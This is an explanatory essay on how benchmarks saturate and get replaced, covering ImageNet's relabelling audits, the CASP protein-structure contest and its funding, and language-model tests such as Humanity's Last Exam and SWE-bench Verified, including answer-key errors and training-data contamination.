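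Researchers kept using ImageNet's classification data after the contest ended. They mostly tested their models on the 50,000 validation images, whose labels anyone could download, and paid more attention to top-1 accuracy, which allows a single guess. The best model in Recht and colleagues' collection scored 96.2% with five guesses but only 82.9% with one, so the stricter measure left much more room for improvement. It also brought back the problem that allowing five guesses had been meant to solve, which is that some pictures show several objects but have only one label. And because the labels were public, nothing prevented researchers from tuning their models to the test.

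### A rebuilt test and two label audits

Recht and colleagues tested for such tuning by making a new test set in the same way as the old one. They took Flickr photographs uploaded around the same time as the old ones, gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the original instructions, and recorded how many workers agreed that each picture showed its class. They chose ten images per class so that the level of agreement matched that of the old validation set, and checked all 10,000 by hand for errors and near-duplicates.

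Nearly all the networks lost between 10 and 14 points of top-1 accuracy, and the best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With five guesses the best model lost six points, which Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress. But the models stayed in almost the same order, and a straight line described the relation between the two scores (in percent) well:

$$\text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2$$

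The slope is evidence against tuning. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images over the years, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than the early ones. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning might have reduced every model's accuracy by the same amount, an effect their experiment could not detect.

Their preferred explanation is that the new pictures were a little harder. When they instead picked the images that workers had agreed on most, the same models scored about two points higher than on the original test. So two sets of correctly labelled photographs from the same pool gave average scores 14 points apart. Engstrom and colleagues later traced the original drop to a statistical bias in how the replication had matched the images (cited in Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020, *Are we done with ImageNet?*). Under either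 explanation, the change in selection affected only the programs, since Shankar and colleagues found that their human labellers did equally well on both sets.

Beyer and colleagues kept the old images and replaced the labels. They used several models to generate possible additional labels for each photograph. Where every model's prediction matched the original label, the researchers kept it. For the remaining 24,889 images, five people judged whether each suggested label was correct. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and the researchers dropped the other 3,163 images because none of their labels was judged correct. A model's answer now counted as right if it matched any accepted label.

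For the weaker half of the models tested, each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with 0.51 for the stronger half. The original labels scored only 90.0% when checked against the new ones, and two models did slightly better. Part of the recent progress had come from learning patterns in how people and procedures produced the old labels. For example, photographs in the class "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A program that recognised every object but had no way of guessing which one the label named would match the old labels on about 30% of these photographs. Two of the best models matched them on 71%.

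Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) counted the errors in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Their algorithm flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 labels as suspicious because a trained model confidently predicted a different label. Five Mechanical Turk workers then reviewed each flagged image, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them supported it. This confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of all labels. Experts also checked a sample of the unflagged images and found problems with 16% of them, which would bring the total to about 20%. That total includes many images whose given label was correct, because in more than half of the unflagged problem cases a second label was correct too.

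Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models, but it nearly reversed their ranking on the 1,428 images where the workers had agreed on a different label. On those images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger networks had apparently learned the labeling mistakes. The mislabeled images made up about 3% of the test, too few to affect the overall scores much, but Northcutt and colleagues calculate that ResNet-18 would outscore the larger ResNet-50 if they made up 9%.

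### Rankings and scores

Hardt argues that benchmark rankings are more trustworthy than scores, and he draws much of his evidence from ImageNet. He calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. To test this idea, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, used noisy web data to build a dataset as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as they could make it. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet.

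Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why this might happen, a close relative of the Rasch model. Suppose each network has a skill $s$, and the difficulty of the images in a test follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Under their assumptions the expected accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the S-shaped cumulative curve of the normal distribution. Choosing harder pictures raises $\mu$ and lowers every score. But $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the same for all the networks, so the one with the higher $s$ stays ahead. The formula gives expected scores, though. When two networks have nearly the same skill, the luck of which pictures are in the test can reverse them.

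That happened at the top of Recht and colleagues' list. The four best models had scored between 82.5% and 82.9% on the old images. On the new ones they all scored 72.1% or 72.2%, with a margin of error of about 0.9 points. The former leader came third and the fourth-placed model came first. These four were two network designs, each in two software versions, so the old list had ranked nearly identical models against each other. The designs that Salaudeen and Hardt compared came from different years and were much easier to tell apart.

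More test images would reduce the role of luck, but they would not fix bad labels. In Beyer and colleagues' results, Noisy Student beat its nearest single-model rival, BiT-L, by 0.83 points on the original labels. With 50,000 images, that is about four standard errors, which most people would consider conclusive. On the new labels, the lead shrank to 0.01 points, or roughly five images. Noisy Student still ranked higher, and only two neighbouring pairs in the whole list changed places. Hardt's claim therefore holds up very well for the ranking, but the ranking alone would not show that the leader's advantage had almost disappeared.

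The ranking also depends on what the models are used for. *LOVM* (2023), a study of how to choose among models trained on both images and text, found that the best model varied across datasets in ways that ImageNet scores did not predict. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (2022) found that the networks whose similarity scores best matched human judgments were relatively shallow or had stopped training early. The match improved with ImageNet accuracy up to a point, then worsened.

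Hardt is right that ImageNet's rankings were more trustworthy than its scores. But people mostly use a saturated test to compare the few leading models, whose rankings are the least trustworthy.

### What took its place

Several contests could have become the next ImageNet. WebVision (2017) also had 1,000 classes, but its 2.4 million training images came from the web without human labels, so programs had to learn from noisy data. *The Fourth Workshop on Fine-Grained Visual Categorization* (FGVC4, 2017), held five days before the last ImageNet workshop at the same conference, hosted a contest in identifying plant and animal species, many of which only an expert can tell apart. COCO already covered finding and outlining objects, with 2.5 million marked objects in 328,000 images, and Russakovsky and colleagues had expected it to become important.

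Each of these took up a problem ImageNet had left open, but none seems to have attracted the whole field as ImageNet did. The reason may be timing more than quality. In 2012 researchers disagreed about the basic method, and they could settle the disagreement by comparing a single score. By 2017 nearly everyone was using the same kind of network, and the remaining problems differed between robotics, biology and search.

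Meanwhile, researchers kept reporting scores on the old ImageNet photographs. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, another audit of the dataset's faults, came out in December 2024.

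## CASP: a contest that changed its question

CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) is a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, held every two years since 1994. ImageNet's organisers closed their contest after programs had solved its main task, but CASP's organisers kept theirs open and changed what they asked entrants to do. The results of CASP's seventeenth round came out around the end of November 2026.

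A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, fairly cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment can take years and may fail. In *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*, Chen quotes John Moult, the computational biologist who co-founded CASP: "Either you have the answer, or you have nothing." CASP tests programs that try to calculate the shape from the sequence, which would save much of the time spent on experiments.

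### How a round works

The targets come from laboratories that are about to solve a structure, mostly with X-rays or electron microscopes. Each laboratory gives the organisers the sequence and keeps the structure to itself. In its call for targets, CASP bars laboratories from disclosing the structure in papers, preprints, conference materials or the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures, until the teams submit their predictions. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structure.

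CASP is a blind assessment, meaning that the answers are not public when participants make their predictions. Some of the answers do not exist when the teams receive the protein sequence, so no program can have seen them in training. ImageNet's organisers, by contrast, had the labels from the start and had to guard them.

Under the rules in CASP (2026), assessors may not compete in the parts of the contest they assess, and participants may not contact them directly with questions. Assessors can add new measures, but where possible they also apply the previous round's criteria so that readers can see how changing the criteria affects the results. A team that does not submit a description of its method cannot give a talk at the conference and receives no recognition from the assessors.

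The 2024 round, CASP16, drew more than 128,000 predictions from 110 research groups in 22 countries, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2026), by the organisers Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues. The organisers assessed the predictions on 101 targets that 56 experimental groups had donated.

The main score for a single protein is GDT_TS, the total score of the Global Distance Test. As University of Virginia's *CASP Competitions* explains, it measures what percentage of a protein's α-carbons, the central carbon atom in each amino acid, lie within a set distance of their experimental positions. The score averages four such percentages:

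$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4}$$

Here $P_d$ is the percentage of residues (the amino acids in the chain) that fall within $d$ ångströms of the right place after a program lays one structure over the other. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the length of a typical chemical bond. If 60% of the residues lie within 1 ångström, 85% within 2, 97% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 85.5.

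In effect, a residue gets full marks within 1 ångström, three-quarters of a mark between 1 and 2, half between 2 and 4, a quarter between 4 and 8, and nothing beyond that. A prediction with roughly the right fold but inaccurate details therefore gets a reasonable score, which was useful when most predictions were poor. But the score does not distinguish between errors smaller than 1 ångström. It also leaves out the side chains, the parts of the amino acids that stick out and do much of the protein's chemistry.

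### AlphaFold and the 2024 plateau

Chen writes that until 2020 scores generally ranged from the 30s to the 50s, and that a prediction scoring in the 20s or 30s looks nothing like the real structure. The contest was useful even then. Moult told Chen that researchers had several times become enthusiastic about methods that CASP showed to be "duds", and that without CASP they would have stuck with those methods for years.

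In 2018 DeepMind, Google's AI company, won with AlphaFold, a neural network trained on known structures. That year, for the first time, programs correctly predicted the general fold of most proteins. In 2020 its successor, AlphaFold2, came so close to the experimental structures that Moult called the problem "largely solved". The best prediction for the median target scored above 90. DeepMind published the program in 2021 and did not enter the 2022 round, but nearly all the leading teams used AlphaFold or a modified version of it. Predictions for complexes (several molecules bound together) became far more accurate in that round.

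By 2024 most entrants were building on some version of AlphaFold, as ImageNet entrants had converged on neural networks after 2012. The best of them did only slightly better than the original AlphaFold, either by giving it better-chosen sequences of related proteins or by running it many times and picking the most promising result. For much of CASP's history, teams that adjusted their predictions by hand had beaten fully automatic servers, but in 2024 the best single group on GDT_TS was a server.

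Scores for single proteins rose slightly between 2020 and 2022 and hardly moved in 2024, although DeepMind had released AlphaFold3 in the meantime. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that programs did not miss the fold of any target.

Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* (2026) reports that DeepMind dissolved the team, although many of its members had left or changed projects more than a year earlier. Moult was not surprised. He thought DeepMind had chosen protein structure because it could tell clearly whether it had succeeded, and then it did. Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard whose group helped lay the groundwork for AlphaFold, said she would have done the same: "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" The contest's organisers, unlike DeepMind, had to decide whether there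 was anything left to measure.

### A ceiling in the yardstick

Kryshtafovych and colleagues think single-protein scores stopped rising because they had reached the limit set by experimental error. CASP scores predictions against an experimental structure, which is itself a measurement. If an experiment places 15% of the residues between 1 and 2 ångströms from their true positions and the rest closer, a prediction that matched the real protein perfectly would get 85% within 1 ångström and 100% at the other three distances, for a score of 96.25. A program could score higher only by reproducing the experiment's errors.

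Wrong answers in MMLU's key also lowered that exam's ceiling, but experts could find and correct them. Experimental error is harder to remove because it takes a better experiment. Some proteins may also have no single correct structure. The CASP16 assessors divided large proteins into parts and scored the parts separately. They judged that nearly all the joints between the parts were probably flexible, so the arrangement of the parts may depend on the protein's surroundings.

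The plateau fits this explanation but does not prove it, because most teams were using AlphaFold and would probably have stopped improving wherever it did. Better evidence comes from a CASP16 assessor who compared how well the predicted and experimental structures fitted the raw microscope data, and was able to suggest possible improvements to the experimental structures of three targets. Parts of the predictions were therefore probably more accurate than the experimental structures used to score them.

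Researchers could measure the ceiling by having two laboratories determine the same structure independently and scoring one result against the other. CASP16 did this for one unusual target, the water and ions around an RNA molecule, and the predictions matched the experiments much less well than the two experiments matched each other. Kryshtafovych and colleagues give no such figure for single proteins and say only that agreement between prediction and experiment is "likely" as high as it can get. That seems right for most small proteins but is less certain for large ones. Of 21 proteins or parts of proteins whose best prediction scored below 90, 18 came from targets of at least 500 residues. Experimental error may explain some of those scores, but weaknesses in the programs may too.

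Programs in the contest still differed in their lowest scores. In 2024, ColabFold, a public server that runs AlphaFold2, had the same median score as AlphaFold3, close to the maximum. But it scored more than 10 points below AlphaFold3 on seven targets, three of which were proteins from viruses.

### What CASP16 found unsolved

Most proteins work in combination with other molecules, and the 2024 results for these combinations were much worse. For protein complexes, the assessors used a measure called F1 to score how well a prediction identified the contacts between the parts. F1 combines the share of predicted contacts that are real with the share of real contacts that were predicted. If a program predicts 100 contacts, 80 of them are real, and the true structure has 100, its score is 0.8. Across 40 targets, the best predictions averaged about 0.8. This was slightly better than in 2022, but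 the targets may have been slightly easier. Kryshtafovych and colleagues have not measured a ceiling for complexes either, though they expect it to be higher than 0.8.

Some targets were much harder than the average suggests. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, more than 30% of the complexes were highly challenging, and each group got only about a quarter of those right. Many were antibodies attached to the molecules they recognise. AlphaFold relies heavily on evolutionary evidence. If two positions tend to change together across related species, they probably touch. An antibody develops within one animal's immune system and has no long shared history with its target, so this evidence is missing. One team did well by using an older, physics-based program to generate many possible arrangements and AlphaFold to refine them, but its predictions were still poor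 for three of the eight targets.

The CASP16 organisers also withheld, at first, the number of copies of each protein in a complex. Earlier rounds had given teams this information, which a biologist starting on a new complex may not know. For about 70% of the targets, many groups worked it out, usually from related complexes.

Programs did even worse on RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA that can also fold into complicated shapes. On 42 targets, almost all the predictions were poor unless somebody had already solved a related structure. Deep learning did no better than traditional methods. The programs found most of the standard pairings between the building blocks of RNA but very few of the unusual ones. On one target, the closest prediction missed all six unusual pairs and added one that was not there. The most likely reason is a lack of examples to learn from. The Protein Data Bank holds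 more than 200,000 structures, most of them proteins, and only 116 of those it released in 2024 contain nothing but RNA.

Researchers usually count a prediction for a drug-like molecule as a success if the molecule's atoms are, on a kind of average, within 2.5 ångströms of their true positions. Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that this is accurate enough for a chemist deciding which compound to make next, and suggest 1 ångström. AlphaFold3, which the assessors ran for comparison, beat every team that entered. Its median error was just over 1 ångström, so about half its predictions met the stricter standard. But nearly all the molecules bound to well-studied proteins from drug companies' projects, and programs like AlphaFold3 do far worse on unfamiliar combinations of protein and molecule.

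Chemists also want to know which of several molecules binds most tightly. CASP16 scored teams' rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The result was 0.42, so about 71% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% for random guessing. Predicting structures had been the goal of the contest for thirty years, but teams ranked the molecules no better when the organisers gave them the true structures and let them try again.

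Many proteins also switch between several shapes. The assessors counted five of ten targets with more than one distinct shape as partial successes. Teams predicted a previously unknown shape with high accuracy for only one of them, and distant relatives of that protein had published structures. In another task, teams had to describe the constant movement of a short flexible link between two parts of a protein. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of experimental data.

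CASP describes the 2024 results as a "performance plateau" both for single proteins, where there was little left to gain, and for RNA, where nearly all the work remained.

### CASP17 and its chosen difficulties

CASP had changed its categories before AlphaFold. It dropped the prediction of local structure, such as coils and strands, after 2002, and made protein complexes a separate category in 2014. For the 2026 round, CASP17, the organisers went further and built the whole programme around the weaknesses of current methods. They say they want to encourage breakthroughs where deep learning "has yet to deliver" and where success would be useful in practice.

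The categories are immune complexes, drug-like molecules bound to proteins, RNA and DNA, molecules with several shapes, and difficult proteins, such as those with more than 1,000 amino acids or few known relatives. CASP17 also tests how well programs judge their own accuracy, but it no longer tests outside methods for judging predictions of single proteins. In 2024, the organisers gave teams about 8,000 predictions for each target and asked them to pick the best. They dropped single proteins from this test because AlphaFold2's own confidence estimates did better on them than any outside method.

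The 2024 evidence gives less support to CASP's choice of membrane proteins, which sit in the walls of cells. CASP lists them among the "critical weaknesses" of current programs, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who include the same organisers, had found predictions for membrane proteins just as accurate as for others. They had only 15 examples from three rounds, so collecting more may be the best reason to include these proteins.

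CASP tells laboratories that want to donate a target that it probably doesn't want one whose structure AlphaFold3 can predict well. This rule of thumb keeps the contest difficult but makes scores from different rounds hard to compare. A team whose program had not changed since 2024 would probably score lower in 2026. The rule is also harder on programs derived from AlphaFold than on unrelated ones, because it selects targets that AlphaFold3 predicts poorly.

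The remedy is to run an old program unchanged on every round's targets. If its score falls by 15 points, the targets have become about that much harder for similar programs. CASP16 had programs that could be used this way. Its assessors compared the entrants with AlphaFold3, with a server running AlphaFold2 and, for drug-like molecules, with a popular program that uses no deep learning.

Entrants accepted the change of question. An undated count by CASP (2026) lists 269 registered groups, 35 RNA targets and 31 protein targets. By then, 103 groups had submitted predictions for RNA and 99 for single protein structures.

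The CASP17 conference took place in Rome. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an early report on the results for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, write that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin took several first places. The team came first in single proteins, in working out how many copies of each protein a complex contains, in complexes overall and in immune complexes. It also led the automatic servers on complexes of proteins with RNA or DNA.

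The supercomputing centre, which was part of the winning team, reported the team's ranks but not its scores. First place in immune complexes could mean that the team solved most of them, or that it failed slightly less often than everyone else. Determining whether the plateau has ended would require comparing the assessors' scores for the team with AlphaFold3's scores on the same targets.

Some of the improvement may have come from better selection among predictions. The team's program, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines and selects among their answers. In 2024, the best prediction from any group was usually better than the top group's, so good answers existed but no team could reliably find them all. A program that combines several engines and picks well could close part of that gap even if the engines themselves had not improved.

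### Who pays the referee

For more than a decade, CASP depended on one grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH's record of the grant, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, lists $638,990 for fiscal year 2024 and an end date of 31 May 2025. Its summary still described predicted structures as "seldom competitive with experiment", which had not been true of single proteins since 2020.

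NIH did not renew the grant in 2025, amid budget cuts. The journal Science broke the news in *Famed protein structure competition nears end as NIH grant money runs out*. In July, Brittany Trang reported for the health news site STAT, in *AlphaFold developer Google DeepMind to fund CASP as NIH funding falls short*, that DeepMind would fund the contest. The money was a one-time gift to keep it going for now. It is less clear who pays for CASP now. The footer of the 2026 round's website still names an NIH institute as sponsor, but that may be left over from the old grant.

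DeepMind's gift raises a concern because DeepMind is the contest's most famous winner, and a sponsor could want easy targets, a measure that favors its work or a friendly assessor. The scientific advisory board for CASP17 also includes John Jumper, who co-created AlphaFold2. He is listed there under DeepMind, although he announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for the AI company Anthropic.

CASP's rules protect the scoring well. A sponsor cannot give its team answers that are still in someone else's laboratory, and assessors cannot enter the category they judge. CASP publishes the predictions and numerical results, so a rival can recalculate a suspicious score. The board also includes leading researchers from other groups, such as David Baker of the University of Washington.

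The choice of questions is less well protected. The rules on blind prediction don't prevent a sponsor from encouraging a category in which it expects to do well, or one that interests its business. DeepMind launched a drug discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, and CASP tests the prediction of how drugs bind. But CASP had introduced that category in 2022, while the NIH grant was running. In its 2026 call for targets, CASP also asks for structures on which AlphaFold3 fails, which would be an unlikely way to favor DeepMind.

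Running out of money is probably a larger danger to CASP than donor influence. A one-time gift gives the donor little influence over later rounds, but it does not fund them either, and DeepMind has less reason to give again now that it has broken up the AlphaFold team. Several smaller sponsors, including some that do not compete, would reduce both risks.

### Which tests could copy CASP

Laboratories keep solving structures for their own reasons, which gives CASP new questions and their answers. They supplied about 1,300 targets over the first sixteen rounds. The questions can be harder than any person could answer, because the answers come from experiments rather than examiners. Once programs could predict single proteins accurately, there were still complexes, RNA and moving molecules to predict, and the assessors had the authority to define new scores for them.

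Other fields of biology have copied the design. Bigler, writing for the NIH institute that funded CASP, names CAPRI, which tests predictions of how proteins interact, and CAFA, which tests predictions of what a protein does. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, launched a looser copy, the Virtual Cell Challenge, in June 2025. Entrants predict how a cell will react when researchers turn down one of its genes. The organisers measured the effects of turning down 300 genes. They released the results for 150 for training, used 50 for a live leaderboard and kept 100 for the final ranking. Those 100 are a private test set and could leak, but next year's challenge could use new genes and measure their effects in cells.

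AI tests could do the same wherever the answer becomes public only after the system has responded. Forecasts of elections or prices are the simplest case. A test of scientific skill could have a model predict the results of experiments that laboratories have finished but not published. A test of computer security could use flaws that a software maker has confirmed but not yet announced, although it would have to run on closed systems because a leaked question could do harm.

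CASP's samples are small. With five acceptable predictions out of eight antibody targets, the standard error of the success rate is about 17 percentage points, so a rise to seven out of eight in the next round could easily be luck. The rounds are also two years apart, which suits laboratories better than AI companies that release several models a year. Targets get scarcer as the questions narrow, and the organisers admit that good ones have become harder to find. Targets can also be kept secret only for a limited time. Some RNA structures can now be determined so quickly that the organisers planned to give teams less time to predict them.

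Most tests of language models cannot work this way, because people write the questions and the answer keys. They can replace the questions every month, but only with ones that they or somebody they can ask already knows how to answer.

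## Language-model tests: ever harder replacements

When language models saturate a test, researchers usually write a harder one. The best-known line of tests began with GLUE in 2018, and most people who wrote its successors said they did so partly because models had saturated earlier tests.

### From GLUE to FrontierMath

Alex Wang and colleagues built GLUE from nine tasks with short texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Programs passed the human score of 87.1 in about fourteen months. By then, the same group had released SuperGLUE, with eight harder tasks, and programs passed its human score of 89.8 in January 2021. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead built MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that tests what a model already knows, without training it for each task.

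GPQA consists of science questions that David Rein and colleagues commissioned from specialists. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics test, has about 300 problems in its first three tiers and 50 research-level problems in a fourth tier added later. Its answers are numbers or other objects that a program can check, and they are very hard to guess.

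| Test | Released | First best score | Latest score | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | about 70 | 91.3 (January 2022) | 45 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 91.3 (October 2022) | 41 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 44% | over 90% (January 2025) | 52 |
| GPQA | November 2023 | 39% | 96.3% (September 2026, Diamond subset) | 34 |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | under 2% | 94% (September 2026) | 22 |
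| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8% | 74.2% (November 2026, with tools) | 22 |

The last column overstates how long the older tests were useful, because a series ends when developers stop reporting the score, which can be long after the test has stopped distinguishing between their models. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, cite MMLU scores above 90%, close to the test's ceiling, as a reason for needing a new test.

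Even so, scores on the newer tests started much lower and rose much faster. The first top score on FrontierMath stood for about six weeks, until OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Epoch AI measured about 10% when it tested the released version of o3 the following spring, with a different setup and selection of problems.

### Humanity's Last Exam

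The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies training data, wanted an exam at the limit of what specialists know. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed to it, competing for a $500,000 prize pool. The questions cover over 100 subjects, from mathematics to the humanities.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) first screened contributors' questions by testing them on several leading models of the day, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 got past the models. Specialists then reviewed these in two rounds.

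Phan and colleagues first described the exam, released on 23 January 2025, as having 3,000 questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* lists 2,700, and the final version has 2,500, so the early scores come from slightly different exams. Some of the cuts removed questions that a search engine could answer. Scale AI used models with web search to find candidates, had people audit each one, and replaced some of the removed questions with good ones held in reserve.

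The best model got about 8% right at first. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) lists a top score of 18.6% on the questions without images as of 1 April 2025. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), whereas the models of early 2025 had answered without them. Some of the 66-point gain over the initial 8% therefore comes from letting the model look things up and run calculations, which helps a good deal on an exam with so many questions about obscure facts.

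Specialists also dispute many of the answers. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for science, estimated that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. The listed answer to one question, about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, was oganesson. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, each lasting a fraction of a second, and it is predicted to be a solid in bulk. FutureHouse blamed the review process, in which reviewers did not have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers had experts recheck the answers, and the experts disagreed with about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health, and about 15% overall.

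An expert who disagrees with the answer key may be wrong, so these figures are not error rates. But if the key is wrong on even 15% of the questions, a model that answers every question correctly would score only about 85%, and a score of 74.2% is much closer to the maximum than it looks. The physics questions seem to be worse, judging by Ansari and colleagues' review.

The organisers responded with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, ran it in October without tools and got 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, 64% for GPT-6 Astra and 60% for Claude Fable 5.1. The first two both scored 78% on the reasoning questions, but only 58% and 50% on the knowledge questions. HLE-Diamond is a more accurate measure than the original exam, but because its top score starts at 68%, scores have much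 less room to rise.

### How much time a filter buys

A first score of 8% is weak evidence of how hard the questions are in general. The organisers had removed the questions the models could answer, so the score had to be low. The models would also have done badly, at least at first, on a school exam filtered in the same way.

A low start also buys less time than one might expect, and the Rasch model gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose that all the questions are equally hard and that the best model's ability grows by $v$ units a month. If the best score is $p_0$ at the start, it reaches 90% after

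$$T=\frac{\ln 9-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}}{v}$$

months. For a test that starts at 44%, as MMLU did, this is $2.4/v$. For one that starts at 8%, it is $4.6/v$, less than twice as long. Filtering moves the test a fixed distance up the scale, and models cover that distance sooner when they improve faster. The rise on Humanity's Last Exam from 8% to 74.2% amounts to 3.5 units in 22 months. At that pace a score of 90% would arrive around June 2027, if the answer key allowed it. HLE-Diamond would get from 68% to 90% in about nine months.

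Real questions differ in difficulty. The filter removes those well below the models' level but keeps many just above it, which a slightly better model can answer. Some questions within the models' ability also survive by chance. A question that each of five models answers correctly 30% of the time has a one-in-six chance of getting past all five, and the same models will then answer it correctly fairly often on the finished exam. The filter also favors questions that exploit the particular weaknesses of the models it uses. When developers fix such a weakness, their models can answer many more of the questions at once. This may partly explain why the best score more than doubled in ten weeks.

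Wrong answer keys are a worse problem, because models nearly always "fail" a question whose key is wrong. Suppose that 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key. Almost all of those 2,100 would have passed the filter, and they would have made up about 16% of the 13,000 survivors. An exam can therefore be faulty even if its contributors were careful, and a stricter filter leaves reviewers with a higher share of wrong keys to catch.

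Samuel Bowman and George Dahl objected to this sort of filtering in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021). They argued that choosing questions because current systems fail them guarantees low scores, but not that the test covers the ability people care about. That is a fair description of the risk, although a test that every model passes would not be very useful either.

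Artificial Analysis uses a milder filter for CritPt, a test of research-level physics. It started from 70 questions and dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. Those questions gave almost no information about these models, so the shorter test measures them about as well as the full set, and dropping the questions is unlikely to let in faulty answer keys. The shorter test does look harder. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the remaining 40 questions, but would score 84% on the full set if it also solved the other 30.

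### SWE-bench Verified

Programming tests had a different history because their makers took the questions from real work. Each task in SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a problem that somebody reported in one of twelve open-source Python projects and the project's programmers later fixed. A model is given the report and the old code and has to write a fix. Hidden tests then check that the fix works and breaks nothing else.

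Some of those hidden tests rejected correct fixes, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each one, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI developers came to report their scores on it routinely when launching models. Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's investigation of the slowdown. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In about a third of the 138, the hidden tests required a detail of the original fix that the task never mentioned. One task was to make a drawing tool read Python's type hints, but its tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation",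 so a model that solved the problem under any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things outside the task. For example, one fix in the mathematics library SymPy had dealt with three separate bugs, but the task described only one.

The 59.4% error rate applies only to tasks that a model had trouble with, not to the whole benchmark. That is 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. If correct fixes fail on all 82, the highest possible score is about 84%, and the best models were three points below that.

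But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks, worth six percentage points, that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. To find out how, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task for up to fifteen turns. All three could recite parts of the benchmark. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the task's description and its fix, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

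This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but weaker evidence of how much that helped them. OpenAI writes that exposed models were more likely to succeed but does not estimate the effect on scores. In one of its examples, GPT-5.2 was working on a task from the web framework Django and used an option it recalled from a later release. This could reflect general knowledge of Django, since an experienced Django programmer might have remembered the option too. With well-known public software, it is hard to distinguish such knowledge from memory of the answers.

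OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026 and told other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best score on that benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while a panel of five engineers per task judged 34.1% to be broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

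The Decoder attributes the 80.3% to Claude Fable 5. That score is surprisingly high for a test with about 30% of its tasks broken, partly because some faults help the model. The engineers thought the tests for 9.4% of the tasks were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Subtracting those leaves about 25% with faults that could block a correct fix, which would put the ceiling near 75%. Fable 5 must therefore have passed some tasks with inadequate descriptions, either by guessing well or by having seen the code. SWE-Bench Pro was still separating models when OpenAI gave up on it, though, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.2% and GPT-5.5 at 58.6%.

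### Hidden questions and fresh ones

OpenAI now wants tests that experienced programmers write from scratch and keep private. Test makers have been moving that way for some time. Private tests made up 40% of Artificial Analysis' overall index in September 2026 and 60% by the end of October.

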